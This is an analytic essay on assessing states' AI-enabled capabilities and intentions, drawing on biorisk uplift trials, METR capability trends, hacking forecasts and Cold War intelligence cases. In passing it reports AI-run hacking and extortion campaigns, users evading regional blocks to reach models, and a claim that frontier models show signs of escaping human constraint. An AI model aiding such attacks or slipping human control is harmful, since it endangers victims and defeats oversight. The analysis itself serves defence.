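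How much an AI model helps depends on who is using it. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who could use Claude 4 models without safeguards scored much higher than those with only the internet, and their plans had fewer critical failures. The internet is the right comparison for a beginner, but a state laboratory already has specialists, who would gain little from textbook answers. They may gain more from agents that run design software, since GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* notes that agents let experts test far more designs than before.

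Even a large uplift is useless to an actor who lacks access, practical skill, materials or organisation. A company can end an actor's access by closing its account, unless the actor runs a model on its own computers. Practical skill includes *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that people acquire by doing a job and find hard to put into words. Materials may have to come from suppliers who check their customers, and a better model cannot replace a missing laboratory. Organisation means keeping a team working in secret for months or years.

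The same steps apply to assessing whether China could use AI to cut electricity in Taiwan. A benchmark might show that an agent can break into a simulated company network. Testers should then give the agent manuals and a replica of the equipment that runs a grid. To measure uplift, they should compare how experienced military hackers, rather than students, perform with and without the agent. The attackers would still need access to the grid operator's real network and somewhere to rehearse. An analyst who has only the benchmark result should not write that China has the capability.

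### The Active Site trial

The best public evidence on whether AI's written answers help people do laboratory work is a randomized trial by Active Site, an American nonprofit, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use large language models as well. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in up to 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

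Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 per cent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent). This difference could easily be due to chance. In the group with models, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent in the other group. The group with models also got further through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

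The models were the best that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI then offered, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and they ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. GPT-5 became available only in the later weeks. Most of these models are now about a year and a half old.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent with the internet and 40 per cent with models. At the actual rates, the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. These chances play the same role as the detection probability for a secret programme. Suppose an analyst thought it equally likely that models double the odds or do nothing, and that the test gives a false positive 5 per cent of the time. A null result should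 lower the probability of a doubling from 50 per cent to about 40 per cent. For a tripling, the same calculation gives 22 per cent. The actual result was slightly unfavourable to the models, so both probabilities should be a little lower.

Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact and estimated that models multiply the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore fair evidence against a huge effect of mid-2025 models on beginners, but only weak evidence against a moderate one. Real operations are harder than the trial, which left out getting materials and setting up a laboratory. The trial also gives little guidance about how much models would help a state with trained staff.

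The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (forecasters with strong track records), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they came out. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the results surprised most of them.

| Success at all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and models |
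|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' estimates were the least accurate, though they knew the most about the work. With only 17 virologists, that could be chance, but experts may also forget how hard a skill was to learn. An analyst who asks a specialist whether an adversary's beginners could do a task should also ask when the specialist last watched a beginner try it.

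### Evidence from stronger models

The forecast depends heavily on why the models did not help. If beginners failed because they lacked hands-on skill, a better model would do little for them, but if the models gave bad advice, the trial was out of date almost immediately.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the DNA task. By the original count, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials requested the right ones, and 12 of those 56 succeeded, which suggested a success rate at the bench of about 21 per cent. But many had requested several possible pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 combined the right pieces with a workable method in their last attempt, so the rate could have been as high as 41 per cent. Those 29 may have been the more able participants, and nobody can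 know how the others would have done with correct advice. Still, mistaken advice was part of the barrier, and the researchers found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes.

Models already give novices large gains on biology work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without, though that figure appears to be a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself rose a little more than threefold, from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, and most answers were still wrong. On one long written test, the two groups did about equally well. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that models made non-experts almost five times as likely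 to write a workable laboratory protocol for recreating a virus. The institute checked the protocols in a laboratory, which makes this stronger evidence than a quiz.

Evidence on experts is more directly relevant to threats from states. In a 2026 Anthropic trial with 33 PhD biologists, those who had a model scored 0.64 out of 1 on planning tasks, while those who had only the internet scored 0.37. Even the best plans from the group with a model were not fully workable.

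These results are consistent with each other if models help most with finding and organising information, less with choosing what to do, and least with doing it. As models improve, their help is extending to the later steps. After seeing the 2025 result, the median forecaster expected only 7 per cent of the group with models to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026. The later transcript analysis is a reason to expect a somewhat higher rate. METR's post on the trial recommends running such trials about every six months, because four new frontier models came out while this one was under way. The trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as some of the better-known biology benchmarks, and finding people who can run one is harder than paying for it.

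### How fast capability is growing

To project a capability, an analyst needs its current level and its rate of growth. METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes 50% of the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. Most of the tasks are in software. In January 2026, METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 196.5 days over the whole period measured, but every 130.8 days since 2023.

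On 20 November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The UK AI Security Institute's trends report of December 2025 gave a doubling time of roughly eight months for hacking tasks alone. That figure is a year old and comes from different tasks, so it does not show that progress has since slowed.

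Analysts know the rate of growth better than the current level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take over each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. But a consistent error in the human times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is about five months of progress at a four-month doubling time. The uncertainty about a single model can be much greater. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66. The range was so wide because the test had too few tasks that the model could not do, according to Lee. At the same doubling time, it spans 15 months of progress.

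Increasing the length of tasks AI can complete by a given multiple is harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are all similarly difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who extended a straight line from progress in the 2-to-30-minute range would have overestimated progress on longer tasks.

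The larger dispute is whether any of these results carry over to ordinary work. METR's update includes tasks that call for judgement, and models do worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff asked models to design new evaluations and considered none of the results useful. Kelly Hong of the research group Epoch AI tried six models on the organisation's own work, and none met the standard for an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

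OpenAI's figures on its own research staff can be roughly compared with METR's results. The Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) states that the company's agents now complete 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. On METR's tasks, the success rate is similar for work that would take a person about 40 hours. The gap is more than tenfold, or about a year of progress at METR's latest rate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* goes further, arguing that the gap is widening, because the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. But OpenAI cautions that staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved. If they now delegate harder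 work, the success rate understates the progress.

An analyst should choose the measure that most resembles the dangerous task. Breaking into a network is like METR's software tasks, because an agent quickly finds out whether it got in and can try again if it didn't. Developing a weapon in a laboratory is more like the work at OpenAI and Epoch, because results come slowly and it involves choices that nobody can check automatically. The same model may therefore be close to a dangerous level in one field and a year or more away in the other.

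### When a state's best models are private

All these tests need access to the model, and even in the United States the public sees only some of the models that exist. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and saw test scores for three internal models that were better than any the public had seen, according to Luisa Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the making of better AI). METR's best guess was that, as of October, Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. No foreign inspector gets that kind of access to a laboratory in Beijing, and Washington doesn't get it to any laboratory it regards as hostile.

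An analyst can set lower and upper limits on the capability of a closed programme. The lower limit is the best model that the state can certainly use, which need not be its own. For example, the Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic caught in 2025 used Claude. The analyst can estimate the upper limit from the state's supply of advanced chips, the electricity its data centres draw, the number of skilled researchers it employs, and how long similar resources took to produce a given result elsewhere. Intercepted messages, defectors, job advertisements and the quality of observed operations can then narrow the range.

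Suppose a state's best public model is eight months behind the public frontier, where models have a 40-hour horizon that doubles every four months. The state's model is then two doublings behind, with a horizon of about 10 hours. If the state's laboratories keep back models that are three to six months ahead of what they release, its best private model has a horizon of roughly 17 to 28 hours. The assessment should give the range and state the assumption behind it, because estimates of unreleased progress are usually guesses based on how American companies behave. A state's laboratories may hold back more than those companies do for secrecy, or less because they lack the chips to train a better model.

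Published scores can also overstate a model's capability. If a developer trains a model on questions close to the test, it will score higher than it performs in use. Testers outside the country can check for this with new questions only if they can download the model, so a private model's claimed score deserves little weight.

### From a trend to a deadline

*Lead time* is the time between deciding on a protective measure and having it work. Screening every order of synthetic DNA, for instance, requires writing rules, building software and getting suppliers to comply. If the dangerous capability will arrive within the lead time, a measure decided on today won't be ready for it.

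Suppose a system's time horizon must double three times, an eightfold increase, to reach a dangerous level. If it doubles every four months, the system will reach that level in 12 months. A safeguard that takes 18 months to put in place would be six months late even if work began today.

| Doubling time | Dangerous level reached in | A safeguard begun today is ready | Last chance to begin on time |
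|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9 months | 9 months late | 6 doublings short |
| 4 months | 12 months | 6 months late | 4.5 doublings short |
| 8 months | 24 months | 6 months early | 2.25 doublings short |

The last column is the lead time divided by the doubling time. With a four-month doubling time, a government would have to begin when the system had only about a twentieth of the dangerous horizon, when its performance would probably not look alarming. With an eight-month doubling time, the government could wait until the system had about a fifth of that horizon.

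Errors in the current level also shift the projected arrival. If the horizon is wrong by a factor of 2.3, the arrival in the four-month case could be anywhere from 7 to 17 months from now. The safeguard is late throughout that range, so more precise testing would not change the conclusion. In the eight-month case, the same error puts the arrival between about 14 and 34 months from now, and better measurement could show whether the government has time.

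The calculation gives the date when a model reaches a given capability level, which may be well before anyone can use it for an operation. If an actor would then need a year to find staff and materials, defenders have another year, and in the four-month case the safeguard is ready six months early. A state that already has a laboratory may need no extra time. METR's post recommends that AI companies, which took months to build filters for dangerous biology, develop and test safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them. The argument also applies to governments, but it does not establish whether a given safeguard is worth building.

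### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, American intelligence made the best-known bad projection of an adversary's capability. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile, and in October it launched the Sputnik satellite on a rocket of the same type. A National Intelligence Estimate of August 1958 judged that the Soviets had the technical and industrial capability to field 100 such missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961, or 1962 at the latest. Politicians spoke of a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960.

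In June 1961, analysts estimated that the Soviets would have 50 to 100 missile launchers by the middle of that year. By September, after satellites had photographed much more of the country, they had cut the estimate to between 10 and 25. The Soviets had about four operational launch pads for the missile, apart from those at their test site, and the United States was ahead.

The analysts correctly judged that the missile worked but overestimated how many the Soviets would build, because they projected how many Soviet industry could produce if its leaders wanted as many as possible. The missile was huge, slow to fuel and hard to hide, and Khrushchev decided to wait for a better one while boasting that his factories were turning out rockets like sausages. The high estimates could persist because American spy planes had seen only part of the Soviet rail network along which such missiles would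 have to travel. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, usually gave the highest estimates, and the Army and Navy gave lower ones.

Analysts who estimate a rival's AI from its chips and electricity can make the same mistake. A state with enough chips to run a million hacking agents may use nearly all of them for commerce. Analysts should therefore label the estimate from inputs as an upper limit and separately estimate what the state has built. Caution alone would not have fixed the American estimates. During the 1960s, after the missile gap, analysts repeatedly predicted fewer Soviet missiles than the Soviets later deployed.

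### Forecasts of AI-aided hacking

The UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on computer security, has published two forecasts that analysts can now check. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024) looked two years ahead, and *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* followed in May 2025. Both use terms that British intelligence assigns to set ranges of probability, such as "unlikely" for 25 to 35 per cent. Analysts can therefore calculate a Brier score for each prediction, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50 per cent gives a score of 0.25.

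| Forecast | Probability used | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced uses of AI in hacking before 2025 (made in 2024) | 30% | None documented | 0.09 |
| Sophisticated uses stay with well-resourced, expert actors (2024) | 85% | Disputable | 0.02 or 0.72 |
| Skilled attackers experiment with automating parts of an attack, such as exploiting flaws and altering malware (2025) | 95% | Happened | 0.00 |
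| Fully automated advanced attacks from start to finish before 2027 (2025) | 30% | None documented by early December 2026 | 0.09 |

The NCSC predicted the timing well. The first documented espionage campaign in which AI did most of the hacking came in September 2025, and people still chose its targets. By November 2026, Google had seen attackers automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws, which is close to what the NCSC had described 18 months earlier. The scores for both "unlikely" events are based only on the public record.

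The forecast about who would benefit is harder to score because the NCSC did not define "sophisticated" precisely enough. In August 2025, within the two-year period, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them, work that would once have taken a team. If that counts as sophisticated, the NCSC was wrong on a forecast to which it gave 85 per cent, and its average score over the four forecasts is 0.23, hardly better than answering 50 per cent every time. If it does not count, the average is 0.05, which is very good.

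Its most prominent forecast, that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks, is even harder to test. The number of nationally significant incidents that the NCSC handled rose from 89 to 204 in the year to August 2025. Nobody has shown how much of the rise was due to AI, and the forecast included no figure for what would have happened without AI.

Four forecasts are too few to establish a track record, and others have underestimated the technology itself. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, published on Planned Obsolescence, reports that its author, who now works at METR, made predictions for 2026 public on 14 January and within weeks considered those on software engineering much too conservative. By contrast, forecasters overestimated AI's effect on laboratory beginners. Analysts should therefore score forecasts of what models can do separately from forecasts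 of what people will manage to do with them, because a correction that improves one could make the other worse.

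## Judging a state's intentions when they are hidden

Tests and trends can establish what a state could do with AI, but states never attempt most of the harm they are capable of. France could sink British ships in the Channel, but Britain does not treat France as a threat. To judge whether a capable state is a threat, an analyst also has to assess its intent, which is harder to observe than chips or test scores.

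### Motives, plans and conditional intentions

A state's intent has several parts, and evidence about one may reveal little about another. A *motive* is what a government wants. A *plan* is what it has decided to do. A *conditional intention* is what it would do if circumstances changed. In the question about Taiwan's electricity, Beijing's motive is public, since it has said for decades that it means to bring Taiwan under its rule. Any plan to cut the power in 2027 would be secret. Even Beijing's leaders may not have settled what they would order during a blockade.

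From 1952 to 1967, Sherman Kent ran the CIA office that wrote national estimates. In *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, Kent (1964) separates facts that somebody knows and hides from us, such as the number of Soviet bombers, from matters that nobody knows because nobody has decided them. To illustrate the second kind, he invites readers to ask a friend about next year's holiday, write down the answer and ask again a year later.

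Spies, intercepted messages and satellites can uncover a government's plan. If the government has not yet decided what to do, though, there is no decision to uncover, and more spying may not improve the estimate. The analyst then has to work from the government's interests, habits and options, and should expect the uncertainty to last until the crisis comes. One advantage for the other side is that it can still influence the decision.

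### The Cuba estimate of September 1962

In the summer of 1962 Soviet ships began delivering arms to Cuba much faster than before. On 19 September the US intelligence agencies issued a Special National Intelligence Estimate on the build-up. They concluded that the main purpose of the build-up was to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attempt to overthrow it, and that the weapons delivered so far were improving Cuba's air and coastal defences. They thought Moscow might later be tempted to add light bombers, submarines and more short-range missiles, if it thought it could do so without provoking the United States.

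The analysts also saw that the Soviet Union could gain "considerable military advantage" from missiles able to hit American cities, or from a submarine base, which they thought more likely. But they judged either step "incompatible with Soviet practice to date" and with Soviet policy as they understood it. Either would have meant running far greater risks with the United States than Moscow ever had. They also predicted that most Latin American governments would expect Washington to remove an offensive base by whatever means were necessary (text reprinted in CIA, 1992), which gave Moscow another reason not to send the missiles.

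On 14 October an American spy plane photographed the missile sites. When the analysts wrote their estimate in September, Soviet leaders had secretly decided months earlier to send the missiles, and the first had already reached Cuba. The analysts used Moscow's habits to predict what it was likely to do, as if the decision were still open. It would have been more useful to ask what the ships had already unloaded.

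Kent's analysts were largely right about the motive. Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, an article in the CIA's own journal, notes that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev feared an American invasion of Cuba, and that the missiles' wider strategic value seems to have been secondary for him. But a wish to protect Castro could have led him to send either anti-aircraft guns or nuclear missiles. Kent concedes that his analysts never went on to argue that Moscow might use long-range missiles to strengthen the deterrent against an invasion.

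### Kent's defence

Kent accepted that the estimate was wrong but disputed that better analysts would have got it right. Human observers in Cuba had supplied more than a thousand pieces of information in the six months to 14 October. The CIA's inspector general later picked out eight that could relate to strategic missiles, but none of them had arrived before the estimate went out. Kent thought two or three of the eight should have made analysts stop and think. However, aerial photographs had repeatedly shown ground observers to be wrong. Kent believed that if the analysts had revised the estimate in early October, they could honestly have done little more than soften "highly unlikely" and point to a new uncertainty.

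Without direct evidence, Kent's analysts had relied on how governments normally behave. His method assumes that a leader is sane, has to consult advisers, understands the country's interests and is well informed. These assumptions hold most of the time, and he credits them with hundreds of correct estimates. They failed here, he wrote, because "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". Kent found some vindication in the outcome, because his analysts had correctly judged how angrily the United States would react, while Khrushchev had misjudged it.

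Leaders sometimes misjudge their opponents, so a forecast of their behaviour has to allow for blunders. If an analyst thinks sabotage through an AI model would be a disastrous mistake for the state that ordered it, that is a reason to judge the sabotage less likely, but not to treat it as nearly impossible.

Kent also defended committing to a judgement, because a planner can't use a list of everything the Soviets might do, easy as it would have been to write. He thought the *worst-case estimate* was even more tempting. It assumes that an adversary will do every harmful thing it can, even when this damages its own aims. Congressional investigators can never accuse an analyst who writes one of complacency. But readers either tire of false alarms and ignore the real one, or become frightened and choose a drastically wrong policy. The list of worst cases for AI is very long, from power cuts to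 epidemics, and a minister who receives it still doesn't know what to protect first.

### The later critique

Smith accepts much of this account but challenges the analysts' assumption that Moscow knew how strongly Americans felt about Castro. Nothing in Kent's article suggests that anybody wrote this assumption down or tested it. If they had, Smith argues, somebody might have asked how Soviet leaders would have learned of the American mood, and Washington might have told them plainly. He admits it is debatable whether this would have changed the forecast.

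Kent compared the advice to see the world through the enemy's eyes to telling pastry cooks about wheat flour, and thought he had already dealt with it. Smith thought Kent's analysts still imagined "a Russian-speaking Western rational actor". This error, expecting foreign leaders to reason as one's own would, is called *mirror imaging*. Smith also describes a "paradox of expertise", in which the people who know a country's habits best may be the slowest to recognise a break with them.

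The CIA's director, John McCone, an engineer and businessman, had told a National Security Council group on 10 August that he expected offensive missiles in Cuba. He held to this view although Kent and other senior colleagues disagreed. One correct dissent is a very small sample from which to conclude that agencies should listen to outsiders, and a scholarly study that Smith cites found no general lesson in McCone's case.

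Smith proposes writing assumptions into the estimate, comparing rival explanations systematically, and warning of unlikely outcomes that would have grave effects. The last proposal also answers Kent's objection to worst cases, because an analyst can describe the missile deployment, give it a low probability and explain what would make it more likely, without predicting it.

Kent was sceptical of one popular remedy, the red team, a group told to think like the enemy. He recalled an intelligence service that built a mock Kremlin staff that included former Communists. The group soon produced flawless Marxist solutions that Stalin or Khrushchev would have ignored. An analyst who asks a chatbot to play a foreign leader risks the same result. Kent put more hope in studying how information reached the Soviet leadership. He suspected that Moscow trusted stolen documents over its own ambassador's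 reports. The equivalent question about AI sabotage is whether a state's leaders believe the victim could trace it to them, regardless of what the victim's own experts think.

### Past conduct, doctrine and official statements

Past conduct is good evidence when the act and the circumstances are similar. In December 2015, hackers working for Russian military intelligence cut the electricity of roughly 225,000 customers in Ukraine without modern AI. That attack is better evidence of whether Moscow would use AI to cut power than any amount of AI-assisted spying, because it involved the same decision to cut power. But precedent misleads when the record of past acts is incomplete. "Soviet practice to date" had included placing nuclear missiles outside Soviet territory. *Operation Atom* (Uhl and Ivkin, 2001) documents a brief deployment to East Germany in 1959.

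Military doctrine is mainly evidence of what a state intends to do if there is a war. Armies train and buy equipment according to their doctrine, so it is expensive to fake. In *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare* (2018), Jeffrey Engstrom of RAND describes Chinese military writing that treats war as a contest between whole systems, in which one side wins by paralysing the other's. This writing makes it more plausible that China would attack Taiwan's infrastructure during a war. It is little evidence that China would do so in peacetime, since armies write doctrine for wars they may never fight.

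A state loses little by making an official statement about its intentions or by acting against it. On 11 September 1962 the Soviet government publicly declared that it had no need to station its missiles in Cuba, although the first ones were already there.

A recent Chinese example is harder to dismiss. On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026), an essay on AI governance. It warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint, and that during an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and might even threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the China analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative. The post also cautions that some may read the essay as the journal's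 own view rather than a change of policy, and that the essay does not call for a slowdown.

The warning also builds on an earlier position. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesman who, two months earlier, had called for stronger safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control". Together the statements are fair evidence that Chinese officials worry about AI escaping control, or at least want others to think so. They are very weak evidence about hostile use, because a government can fear losing control of AI and still be willing to use AI it does control against a rival.

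In the *Qiushi* essay, 青原 writes that criminals used AI for automated attacks on the water and power systems of several cities around the world in 2026, but names none of the cities. A government that planned to cut Taiwan's power in a war could publish that complaint as easily as one that would never do so.

The journal's preferred starting point for cooperation is more revealing. Qiushi's follow-up of 27 November, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), proposes beginning with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief, and holding long-term talks on autonomous weapons. That suggests low expectations of early limits on military AI. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, Donald Trump announced that they had agreed on joint guardrails, and his treasury secretary added that people should stay involved in military decisions. According to jacquesthibs, China's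 record of the meeting is short and gives little more detail. An analyst should give more weight to a commitment that both governments have published in the same words, because each would lose more by breaking it.

### Costly signals

A signal reveals intent when an actor with the opposite intent would find it too expensive to send. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied this idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They distinguish four ways in which a signal can be costly:

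- *Tying hands:* a government makes a public commitment that would embarrass it if it backed down, for example a promise to keep people in control of certain weapons.
- *Sunk costs:* it pays at the start and can't recover the money, as when it builds large facilities for testing AI systems.
- *Instalment costs:* it accepts a burden that continues, such as regular accounting for the chips in its data centres.
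- *Reducible costs:* it pays at the start but may earn the money back, for instance by investing in models whose workings people can interpret.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a state plans to sabotage foreign customers through its AI models. The state promises not to. If 95 per cent of harmless states and 90 per cent of hostile ones would make that promise, the estimate falls only to 29 per cent. If the state instead lets foreign inspectors examine its models, which 80 per cent of harmless states but only 20 per cent of hostile ones would do, the estimate falls from 30 to just under 10 per cent.

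A refusal is harder to interpret. On the same figures, it would raise the estimate to 63 per cent. But many harmless states would also refuse, to protect trade secrets. If only 40 per cent of harmless states would accept inspection, a refusal would raise the estimate to just 36 per cent. The analyst therefore has to estimate how often harmless states refuse inspection before treating a refusal as suspicious.

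A costly action is weaker evidence of an actor's intentions if the actor had another reason to take it. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner cite Anthropic's decision to delay the release of its first Claude model as a costly signal of restraint. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar argument in 2026, which the blogger thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei lists choices that cost the company money, such as withholding its Mythos-class models from general release between February and June and refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control. The blogger agrees that the costs were substantial but thinks other considerations forced several of these choices. Likewise, if a state would have opened its data centres anyway to attract foreign investors, an inspection there reveals less about its intentions.

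### Capability as evidence of intent

An actor's capability can be evidence of intent when only one purpose would justify the expense. McCone used this reasoning about Cuba when he suspected that the Soviets had installed anti-aircraft missiles to protect something more valuable. The inference is weak for general-purpose technology. Every large economy wants advanced chips and capable models, so a state's possession of them is almost no evidence that it plans to harm anyone. The missile gap was a warning against inferring plans from capacity.

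Specialised work is more revealing. One Chinese researcher set 12 targets in Taiwan as the default scenario for software that plans the suppression of air defences, which shows that the researcher had a particular war in mind. But armies prepare for wars their governments hope to avoid, so the software is at most evidence of a contingency plan.

### What leaders and intelligence services rely on

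Keren Yarhi-Milo studied what evidence governments have used to judge an adversary's intentions. Her *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) draws on about 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports from three cases: Britain's view of Nazi Germany in the 1930s, the Carter administration's view of the Soviet Union, and the Reagan administration's view of the Soviet Union as the Cold War ended.

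She found that leaders relied on their own theories and on vivid information, above all their impressions of the people they met, and that they sometimes ignored costly signals. After their meeting in September 1938, Neville Chamberlain wrote that Hitler seemed a man "who could be relied upon when he had given his word". Meeting Mikhail Gorbachev also changed Ronald Reagan's mind, and Reagan's impression was much closer to the truth. Jimmy Carter's national security adviser saw a pattern of expansion in Soviet conduct in Africa, while his secretary of state saw opportunism in the same conduct.

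Intelligence services inferred an adversary's intentions mainly from its military forces, whose weapons they had spent years learning to count. In Reagan's second term, this made them slower than the president to recognise the change in Soviet policy, because Soviet forces changed later.

Three cases cannot establish a universal rule, but they suggest what to expect with AI. A minister may return from a summit convinced that the other side is sincere, while intelligence agencies point to its growing stock of chips. Both may be reporting accurately, but neither observation would help much to tell a hostile state from a harmless one.

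### Whether anyone can know a great power's intentions

Sebastian Rosato argues in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2015) that great powers can't be confident about each other's intentions and must expect to compete. Intentions exist in the minds of a few people who have reason to hide or misrepresent them. He finds that a hostile state could often look the same as a peaceful one in the evidence other scholars recommend, including ideology, form of government, arms-control agreements and past actions. Future intentions are even harder to judge, because leaders and circumstances change.

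Four scholars replied in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (2016), an exchange in the journal *International Security*. Charles Glaser's main objection is that governments do not need near certainty, since partial information can change the best policy. Andrew Kydd argues that a state that wants peace can show it through costly signals, which are steps that would be too dangerous for a state planning to attack. Mark Haas and John Owen argue that ideology and domestic institutions can provide evidence of a state's intentions.

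Glaser's objection is the most useful to an analyst of AI threats. In the inspection example, the estimate fell from 30 to 10 per cent. Rosato could fairly reply that 10 per cent is still far from confidence, but a government might buy the foreign model at 10 per cent and reject it at 30. Rosato's argument is strongest over long periods, because what a state will want in ten years depends on decisions that nobody has taken yet and that future leaders may take. An assessment can therefore reasonably give a narrow range for next month but should give a wide one for 2036.

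### Five biological research cases

Anthropic's five September 2026 cases show that an observer may learn little about intent even from reading the actor's own messages. Three cases concern viruses and two concern toxins, and the work in each could support medicine or a weapon. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries and did not assert that the scientists meant harm.

Some details look suspicious. In one case, civilian researchers appeared to be behind a project to alter a virus, but a military institute was to carry out the work. Later papers from the project described what the virus had lost rather than what it had gained. In another case, a researcher on a national programme told Claude to keep the identities of the agents vague in progress reports. Users reached the company's models through resellers, proxy servers and throwaway email addresses.

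Other details fit ordinary science. One project's stated aim was to find new painkillers and antidepressants. Another proposed to remove a viral gene and confirm that this weakened the virus. In one of the more worrying virus cases, the company estimated that its older models had provided mainly clerical help.

The covert access may be the least informative evidence of intent, even though it seems the most incriminating. Anthropic does not offer its services in the regions concerned, so anyone there who wants to use Claude has to disguise their location, whether they study vaccines or weapons. The scientists themselves may not know the final purpose of their work, as most of Biopreparat's did not. Anthropic concludes that a filter can't reliably infer intent in such technical fields, and that the company also needs to verify the user and the institution.

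### Testing three explanations

*Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), by the CIA veteran Richards Heuer, sets out a method designed for this kind of evidence, called *analysis of competing hypotheses*. The analyst lists the possible explanations, then checks how well each clue fits each explanation. A clue that fits them all equally well doesn't help the analyst choose between them, however sinister it looks.

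The table applies the method to an invented case that combines clues from several of Anthropic's cases. A *weapons programme* aims to produce a usable weapon. A *defensive hedge* is military research into what an enemy might use, which also preserves the knowledge to build a weapon later. *Ordinary science* has neither purpose. The percentages are illustrative and give the chance of seeing each clue if a given explanation is true.

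| Clue | Weapons programme | Defensive hedge | Ordinary science | Does it discriminate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The work has harmful and peaceful uses | 100% | 100% | 100% | No, the company chose the cases for this |
| Covert access to the model | 95% | 95% | 95% | No, every user in the region needs it |
| A stated medical or protective purpose | 90% | 90% | 90% | No, it is true or a convenient cover |
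| A military institute will do the work | 60% | 60% | 15% | Yes, against ordinary science only |
| Progress reports keep the agent vague | 40% | 30% | 10% | Yes, mostly against ordinary science |
| No sign of mass production or delivery | 80% | 98% | 99% | Slightly, against a weapons programme |

Suppose the analyst starts with 5 per cent for a weapons programme, 15 per cent for a defensive hedge and 80 per cent for ordinary science. Multiplying each starting figure by the percentages in its column, then scaling the results to add up to 100, gives 20, 55 and 25 per cent. The defensive hedge is now the most likely explanation. But the weapons programme has only gone from a third as likely as the defensive hedge to slightly more than a third, so the analyst can use these clues to detect military involvement but learns little from them about what the military wants.

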